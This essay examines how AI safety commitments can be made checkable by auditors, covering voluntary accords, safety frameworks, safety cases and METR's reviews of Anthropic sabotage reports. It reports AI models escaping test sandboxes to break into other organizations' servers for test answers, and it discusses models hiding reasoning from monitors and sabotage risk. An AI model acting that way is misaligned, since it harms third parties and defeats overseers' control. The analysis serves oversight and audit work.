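# Auditable steps for AI risk: what a verifiable risk-reduction plan would need to contain

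## Why people ask for AI safety measures that outsiders can check

In an AI safety audit, qualified outsiders check whether an AI company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. Such audits are still rare. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

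Some of the people who run AI companies describe their own products as dangerous. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged the whole industry to slow down improvements to its models, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell from such an appeal whether anything changed afterwards. People therefore ask for auditable steps, which are commitments worded so that a competent outsider can determine from evidence whether the company carried them out.

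### Frontier developers and four kinds of risk

People want checkable safety measures mainly from frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI systems at or near the best available capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best, so a system leaves the class as better ones arrive. A company that significantly extends the capabilities of someone else's frontier model also counts as a developer, but a hospital that only installs the model does not. Developers come first because a flaw they fix is fixed for every product built on the model.

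Under this proposal, auditors would cover four kinds of risk. One is deliberate misuse, where someone uses the system to cause harm. The Federation of American Scientists recalled in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. A criminal could use that skill to break into computer systems.

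Another risk is unintended behavior, where the system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Examples include wrong medical information, faulty code, and loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they fail to stop it in time. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers to get the answers to the test.

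Theft and tampering are a separate category. Attackers usually want the model's weights, the numbers set in training, because anyone who has them can run a copy without the developer's safeguards. Unauthorized use is a less serious breach. Hart reported in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* that outsiders had apparently gained access to Claude Mythos while Anthropic was withholding it from the public as too dangerous to release.

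Lastly, some harms build up through prolonged use, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son over months of conversation; OpenAI denies responsibility. Tests made up of single questions and answers can easily miss this kind of harm.

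### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "evaluation," "verification" and "audit" loosely, but they mean different things. An evaluation measures properties of an AI system or of the organization that runs it. For example, a developer might send its new model a batch of requests for help with a cyberattack and report that it refused 99 percent of them. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as whether the developer tested the model it actually released and whether the result was 99 percent. A developer can publish hundreds of evaluations that no one has verified. An audit is broader than either. The auditor systematically examines records, systems and staff, verifies claims, and compares what the company does with a standard, which might be a law, industry practice or the company's own written policy.

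It also matters who does the checking, because a company that assesses itself has the best access but the least credibility. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to distrust a self-assessment even when the staff are honest: close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts, and a company racing to release a product puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow a review or sign off early.

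A customer has no such conflict of interest. A bank deciding whether to buy a model wants accurate results and can test the model on the bank's own work. But the bank sees only the finished product, rarely employs people who can judge it, and repeats tests that every other buyer is also running. It also has little reason to look for harms to strangers.

An independent third party can in principle supply credibility and expertise, and can carry lessons from one developer to another. There is some evidence that this works. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety problems before release, and the developers then fixed them. But third parties usually lack access. Most work from public information and public products, and when a developer lets them see more, it does so under a private contract that gives it considerable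 control over timing, scope and publication.

### The skeptics' case and the safety advocates' case

Skeptics of AI danger have a good argument for demanding something checkable. A warning that advanced AI might end in catastrophe does not specify what observation would count against it or what a legislator or an engineer should do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a version of this argument in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that none of the ways to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI is reliable. Nothing comparable has happened, so there are no past frequencies to use. There is also no theory from which to derive the number, and experts' guesses differ enormously, with no track record to show whose to believe. They concluded that governments should not base policy on such estimates.

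Other skeptics object to tone or motive. Stan (2026), in *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, reported that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's first public sale of shares and called his comments "panic-inducing". Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accepts that anxiety about AI is rational but finds the alarm of mid-September 2026 absurd and irresponsible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. That distinction is useful to auditors because they can examine the safety of a particular system regardless of anyone's views on doom.

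*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds to the suspicion about motives. Alexander argues that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, and that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. This is decent evidence that the worry is sincere, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the survey's estimates are still guesses. A chief executive's sincerity also doesn't prove that the company's safeguards work.

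Safety advocates make the same demand, but they take the warnings seriously and doubt that companies will keep voluntary pledges under competition. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, says that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts: "They kind of write their own rules." The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted by Charbel Raphael, thinks that no frontier company has a good plan for containing highly capable AI, "especially while also racing full speed ahead".

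A careful developer pays for testing, security and delay, but a careless one can make the same public claims without those expenses. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay the careful firm more. Brundage and colleagues call this adverse selection, a common problem in economics. They argue that audits help by making the difference visible, so that careful firms can win customers. They concede that audits also cost money, and that if only some companies submit to them, the responsible ones may end up at a disadvantage. Voluntary auditing could therefore fail for the same reason as voluntary pledges.

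### Why publishing more does not settle the matter

Some of the material about a model's risks and safeguards should stay secret, so having developers publish everything is not a good alternative to outside checks. A full account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would be useful to that person, and a detailed description of safeguards helps people get around them. Developers also run some systems only in-house, and testing the public product reveals nothing about those systems.

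A recent case shows the limits of publication. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report assessing the dangers of its own systems, with a section on AI that automates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, then read a private version and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

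Outsiders cannot easily redo that judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other AI developers. That reason may be good, but the redactions are also commercially convenient, and the public cannot tell which consideration led to them. Publishing the hidden evidence would not have settled the argument either, because much of it was open to several readings and researchers on both sides remained unsure how to interpret it.

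A large volume of documents is itself a problem for auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors need access to people above all. Publication is therefore useful mainly to someone with the skill and standing to question what is published. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labor in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, under which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get the power to check it.

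### From the 2020 proposal to the summer of 2026

Calls for AI safety measures that outsiders can check predate the current alarm about AI. In April 2020, Brundage, then at OpenAI, and several dozen co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. AI companies had by then issued many statements of ethical principle, but the paper argued that outsiders could not hold anyone to them. It asked developers to instead make verifiable claims, precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. The proposed sources of evidence included third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, shared records of incidents, logs that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did, and precise measurement of computing power.

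Governments first relied on voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies made promises to the White House that included internal and external testing of their systems before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The paper also found that many commitments were too vague for a reader to determine whether the company had kept them. This is a more serious problem than the low scores, which are perhaps natural in a young field.

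In January 2026 Brundage announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits and works on standards for them but does not conduct audits itself. Kahn reported that it had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, some of it from current and former employees of frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published the day of the announcement, proposes four assurance levels for grading how much confidence an audit deserves.

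In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. The company had been measuring their hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The models got out and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, called the episode a "warning shot". The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation the same day.

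The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, in the worst case reaching a database of live company data. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organizations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the access. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but nobody had verified this, in the sense used above. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment, but its involvement did not prevent the incidents. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by a Claude model in one of its own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*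 recounts.

Anthropic later revised its first account of the incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to give to METR, its staff found a batch that the original search had missed, which included a fourth break-in from January 2026. Anthropic also withdrew much of its explanation. In July it had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models had appeared to mistake real targets for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, that their conduct was reckless, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

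Anthropic's own employees, not METR, made the discovery, but they did so while preparing for an outsider's visit, after an internal review had missed it. METR's investigators now have an agreement for an initial eight weeks of wide access to transcripts and staff. However, as Krywko reported that month, there is no settled standard yet for what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer should involve.

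## What makes a commitment checkable

An auditor compares what a company did with what it promised, so a vague promise limits what an audit can find. If a developer says that it takes biological risk seriously, an auditor could read all of the company's files and still have no grounds for reporting that it broke its promise. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends that companies announce what they are doing, demonstrate it where relevant, and distinguish their plans from their binding commitments. Auditors need that last distinction because a company can change a plan without breaking a promise.

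### The parts of an auditable step

An auditable step has ten parts: a claim, the systems it covers, a threshold or trigger, a required action, a named owner, a deadline, the evidence to be kept, a checker, a pass/fail rule, and a consequence for failure. A commitment can sound firm even if it lacks several of these.

The claim is the statement about the world that the step supports, such as "an untrained person cannot use this model to make a biological weapon." Without a claim, a company can finish the work and nobody can tell whether it achieved anything. For example, many companies have promised red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, but a company can keep that promise and ignore every finding.

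If a commitment is vague about which systems it covers, a company can later claim that its system is exempt. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the promises that seven companies made that July. The promises about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, both already in use. The document also leaves unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of some later release. If it means the later date, a company that trained the world's second-best model could say that the promises didn't cover it.

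A trigger determines when the company has to act. Without one, the company decides for itself when a danger has arrived, often just before a release, when it has the most to lose from delay. The required action has to be equally specific. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, gave an example in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Google DeepMind's first safety framework defined levels of dangerous capability and listed possible safeguards, but it let the company decide case by case which safeguards went with which level. An outsider who learned that a model had reached a level still wouldn't have known what the company had to do.

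A checkable commitment needs a named owner, so that the auditor can hold someone accountable and departments can't blame each other. It also needs a deadline, because otherwise the company can always say it is still working on it. For AI models, an event is often a better deadline than a date. A company that promises safeguards "by June" could release the model without them in April and still keep its promise. A promise to have them in place "before any customer can use the model" rules this out.

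The company also has to preserve the evidence before anyone asks for it. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts its first search missed, nobody would have learned of the fourth break-in.

Someone other than the commitment's owner should do the checking, and the rule for pass or fail should be set before the results are known. Otherwise the company can decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results. Outsiders also need to see the rule. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House went over a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it. One critic complained of "secret, voluntary rules". Without seeing the framework, the public can't tell whether the companies follow it.

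Finally, there must be a consequence for failing to meet the commitment. It could be a fine, but the simplest consequence is to delay the release.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment pairs a trigger with a required action. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if they are not ready, the developer delays release or further development. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and later wrote a paper introducing it to people outside the AI companies.

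In his main example, the trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep a copy of it.

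Conditional commitments appeal largely because people can agree to them without agreeing on when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects such models next year gets safeguards then if they are right, while someone who expects none has agreed to little more than the cost of testing. These commitments also avoid some of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to policy built on extinction probabilities, since nobody needs to estimate one to write or check a commitment.

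It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices a laboratory and the model, tell them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group without the model. Researchers can approximate this with a harmless organism that poses similar practical problems, but doing so is slow and expensive. Most developers in 2024 therefore used quick tests, such as questions about biology, that were strictly easier than the real task. A model that did badly on these tests was very unlikely to manage the real task. Karnofsky also suggested a buffer, so that the safeguards take effect when a model gets near the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it.

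This reasoning works only while models do badly on the easy tests. Once a model scores well, the tests can no longer show that it is safe, though they don't show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for weapons assistance, so it switched on stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did much the same that July with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies can fairly say that they kept their commitments, and both interpreted the "if" in those commitments strictly, acting because they could not rule out the danger rather than waiting for proof.

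The companies have also loosened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would announce any such change. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training on its own whenever its safeguards were not ready. It argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

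Even if that argument is correct, an auditor who compares a company with its current policy would find full compliance before and after each of these changes. A checkable commitment therefore needs a rule for amendments, for example that a model stays under the policy version in force when its testing began. AI Lab Watch suggests that where acting alone would put a company at too great a competitive disadvantage, it can commit to take the step if all the other frontier developers do, and explain what assurance it would accept that they are doing so.

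### Turning "we take biological risk seriously" into a step

The table shows one way a developer could turn this sentence into a commitment that an outsider can check. The numbers are illustrative, and setting real ones would require the judgment of biologists and security specialists.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | People without training in biology cannot get enough help from the company's models to produce a pathogen capable of mass casualties. |
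| Systems covered | Every model that the company trains or substantially modifies, including models that only its staff use. |
| Trigger | The model matches the median specialist on laboratory troubleshooting questions that an outside body keeps secret, or the company has not run this test. |
| Required action | The company installs filters that block such help and moves the weights to its most secure storage. |
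| Owner | The head of safety, who has written authority to stop a release. |
| Deadline | Before anyone outside the team that built the model can use it; again after every change to the filters, and at least every six months. |
| Evidence | The exact model version, test settings, full transcripts, filter logs and the signed release decision, for five years. |
| Checker | An outside team that the company did not select alone and that may rerun any test. |
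| Pass or fail | Ten specialists make 300 attempts to get a usable answer past the filters, and a security team spends four weeks trying to copy the weights. Any success is a fail. |
| Consequence | The model stays unreleased. If people are already using it, the company cuts off access within 72 hours and publishes the fact that it failed. |

Some of the wording closes loopholes. An untested model counts as dangerous because a developer could otherwise avoid the trigger by skipping the test. The questions are secret so that a developer can't train a model to do badly on them or to refuse only those questions. The trigger will also catch some harmless models, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than coaching a novice through it. Legitimate scientists will bear some of the burden of that error, because the filters will sometimes block their questions.

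If all 300 attempts to get past the filters fail, the pass rule is met, but the checker can say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 1 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of succeeding. The probability that all 300 fail is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent. In general, *n* failures in a row put the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* with the same confidence, so a limit of one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 attempts.

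Even this is generous to the developer, because the attempts are not really independent. Ten specialists share habits and may all miss the same trick, while a stranger who finds one that works can reuse it and post it online. A pass means ten skilled people failed to beat the filters in 300 tries, which is useful evidence for the claim but well short of proof. Writing the claim next to the pass rule lets a reader see the gap between them.

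### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump posted a one-page document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to WNYC's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, he had signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

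The fullest account of the text is in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
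2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The September text lists required actions and provides for someone to check them, which is more than most statements of principle do. It has no dates, thresholds, penalties or rules about evidence. The closest it comes to a rule for passing is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so the auditor can truthfully give a clean report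 on weak controls that work as designed.

The companies agreed to deadlines two months later, when they met on December 3 with the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials that Trump set up to oversee the accord. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

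The promise to hire an auditor is easy to check on the surface, because a reporter can ask each company for the auditor's name on January 1. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on December 31, even if the auditor never delivers a report. The published terms also do not specify what the auditors may see or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings.

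Forming an internal team is checkable in the same limited sense. WNYC noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before, so a company that already has a safety team may only need to name it. The roadmap is more promising because its announcement would be public and it could supply the missing thresholds and dates, though it could also be just a short statement of good intentions.

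The January items are harder to check. Each company writes its own minimum standards and has not promised to publish them, so an outsider would have to take the company's word that they exist, and even a very low standard would meet the deadline. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet, so a company that tried and failed to do this would still have kept its commitment. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor, though the September text gives examples.

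An outsider can therefore check by early January whether a team, an auditor and a roadmap exist, but none of the five commitments provides a way to check whether any of the three is good.

### Whether a voluntary start is worth having

Supporters don't claim the accord is finished. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono calls it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord aims to balance regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

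Karnofsky's paper contains a better argument for starting with voluntary commitments. Nobody yet knows how to word these commitments well, and companies that adopt them voluntarily can find out which versions work before a legislature writes one into law. A voluntary accord may also be the only federal accord possible for now, because Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. And the signatories did go from no dates to five in about nine weeks.

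Critics reply that the companies are still assessing their own work. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" just after the companies had disclosed hacking by their own models. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot compel companies to comply. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers have long had a body of that kind, but a regulator with legal power over it oversees its work.

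A voluntary start is also harder to justify the second time. In 2023 the companies told the White House they intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later, the accord's signatories agreed only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), used a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies on the eight commitments from 2023. The sixteen were the original seven signatories and nine that joined later. Companies received credit for conduct they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

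A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that met their criteria. A company with excellent security might score zero because it does not disclose its defenses, sometimes for good reason. The study therefore shows that a diligent outsider could not confirm that companies had done about half of what they promised, not that they broke those promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify. For security, a confidential inspection by an outside auditor would probably work better than publication.

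### Do measurable steps crowd out important ones?

Some people who want safer AI distrust lists of measurable steps because they worry that a company will do what is on the list and neglect what isn't. The accounting scholar Michael Power made the general case in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that as audits spread, organizations rearrange themselves to be easy to audit, and auditors come to examine systems of control instead of the work those systems are meant to control. The accord fits this description rather well, since its external auditors assess the controls.

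Risk-reduction plans for AI could strongly favor what is easy to measure. It is easy to count how many dangerous biology questions a model refuses, but there is no accepted measure of whether a model has the goals its developer intended, which may matter more. Safety researchers can't work on that problem while they are assembling records for an auditor. When a company passes an audit, the public may also feel safer than the audit justifies.

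The break-ins by Anthropic's models are the best evidence that routine checks are useful. Honestly completing a checklist item such as "Confirm before each run that the test machine cannot reach the internet" would probably have prevented them. Vague promises gave the company's staff no reason to check. However, that item is easy to write in hindsight. A checklist covers only the failures that somebody has already imagined, and an AI system that is improving quickly will produce others.

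Better design can meet part of the objection. A step can test a result, such as whether ten specialists got past the filters, rather than only confirm that the company has a red team. The auditor can keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. The auditor can also have a standing duty to report any serious danger, whether or not it is on the list. But this duty brings back the personal judgment that checkable steps were supposed to reduce, and two competent auditors may disagree.

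The objection is therefore strong against steps like the December deadlines, which a company can meet as long as the required things exist, and weaker against steps that test a safeguard by attacking it. It also applies to any list of steps as a whole, because a company might pass forty well-designed steps and still be running a dangerous system if they were the wrong steps or left a gap. Someone has to explain in writing why the steps are enough when taken together, so that an auditor can challenge the explanation.

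## The written safety argument an auditor examines

An auditor who wants to know why a company thinks its AI systems are safe starts from three documents. The safety framework is a standing policy on which capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards they require. The risk report describes the company's current models and how much danger they pose. The safety case is the argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

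These documents depend on one another. A risk report can't show that a model is below a danger threshold if the framework never defined one, and a test result means little without an argument for why it bears on the danger. The risk report and the safety case are often one document. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, contain an argument about each danger they cover.

### What the frameworks contain

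METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025 and lists nine recurring elements. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine defined capability thresholds, nine stated when they would halt a release, and eight stated when they would halt development. Only seven committed to elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do during testing.

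Companies that cover the same danger define their thresholds for it differently. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. With either baseline, a company can't excuse a new model by saying that last year's models already gave the same help. Anthropic's threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, but it doesn't specify a baseline.

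The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for each threshold that catastrophe is unlikely. Earlier versions listed the controls that a dangerous model would need, but Anthropic found such lists too rigid. It admits that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good argument. An auditor therefore has to judge an argument rather than check off a list of controls.

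Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover the evidence about the models, the safeguards and how well they work, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The company must also report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report, which helps an auditor hold it to its own descriptions.

The policy requires outside review when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. Anthropic's leadership decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it had not concluded that any model in the three METR reviews below had done so. The policy also requires a review whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governing body separate from the board, asks for one, though that review may stay private. The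 trust gained this power only on April 29, 2026, after METR had begun all three reviews, so neither rule required Anthropic to seek them.

### Taking a safety case apart

Other industries used safety cases before they were applied to AI. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to argue in writing that their installations were safe. A safety case has four parts: a top claim, the sub-claims that together support it, the evidence for each sub-claim, and the assumptions that connect the evidence to the sub-claim.

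Suppose that a developer's top claim is "this model cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon." It first has to define its terms. A novice might be someone with no laboratory training, and help might be material if it goes beyond what that person could get from a search engine. A small safety case could then look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The filters stop novices from getting help with weapons. | Ten specialists failed to get past the filters in 300 attempts. | Every request to the model goes through the filters. |
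| Nobody can steal the model and run it without filters. | A security team tried for four weeks to copy the weights and failed. | Real thieves are no more capable than the security team. |
| Whatever the filters let through is too little to matter. | With the filtered model, novices did no better on a harmless substitute task than novices with only a search engine. | The substitute task is no harder than making the weapon. |

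Suppose the developer launches a coding product that reaches the model by a new route, and nobody connects the filters to it. The evidence in the table is still accurate, but the specialists who failed 300 times were attacking a different product. The first sub-claim is now false. The second may still be true, but it no longer helps, because nobody needs to steal a model they can use unfiltered through the coding product. The third loses its support, because the novices in the trial used the filtered model.

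The top claim has therefore lost its support, although it could still be true if the model has too little knowledge of biology to be useful. A developer that had also tested the unfiltered model and found it useless to novices would have a second argument that did not depend on the filters. For each assumption, an auditor should ask whether the top claim would still have support without it, and who would notice if it proved false.

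Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic. In August 2026 the company disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous content. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog rud.is, the discovery changed the company's rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though the new rating was no higher than "low."

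A long argument can be unreliable even when each step is probably sound. If a case needs ten independent assumptions and an auditor is 95 percent sure of each, the probability that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the auditor shouldn't be 95 percent sure of the whole argument. The remaining 40 percent isn't the probability of disaster, because a false assumption often does no harm.

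Real cases are much larger than this example. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, and the part on misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions, breaks the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the factors. Most of Anthropic's later claims also depend on its first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to reason or act without leaving signs. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one did. Mowshowitz also doubts that arguing against eight listed routes to catastrophe rules out unlisted ones. His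 doubt is reasonable, since the models' break-ins that summer had surprised the people running the tests.

### METR's review of the 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) was the first published attempt at something like a safety case for a frontier model's own behavior. It examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

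They considered nine ways it could happen, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. Three general claims supported the conclusion: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR began its official review in August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a critique by its own internal review team, samples of test data, and evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below an earlier threshold. METR also sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability. METR wanted to compare the company's answers with those of employees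 who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The checklist uncovered a weak assumption. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read this text for signs of bad intent. But if training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. There is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but it seems not to have looked closely enough until METR asked.

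METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine routes. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4, even if it couldn't hide a complicated plot, might do simple reasoning without writing it down, such as recognizing a test or pursuing a bad goal by something like instinct. Good behavior in tests would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR still thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models.

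An earlier draft of METR's review raised six significant and seventeen minor issues, and the published version raises three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic addressed many of METR's points between the two versions, though METR also added some new ones. METR found the redactions reasonable but could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report

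Anthropic wrote a second sabotage report in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of the internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

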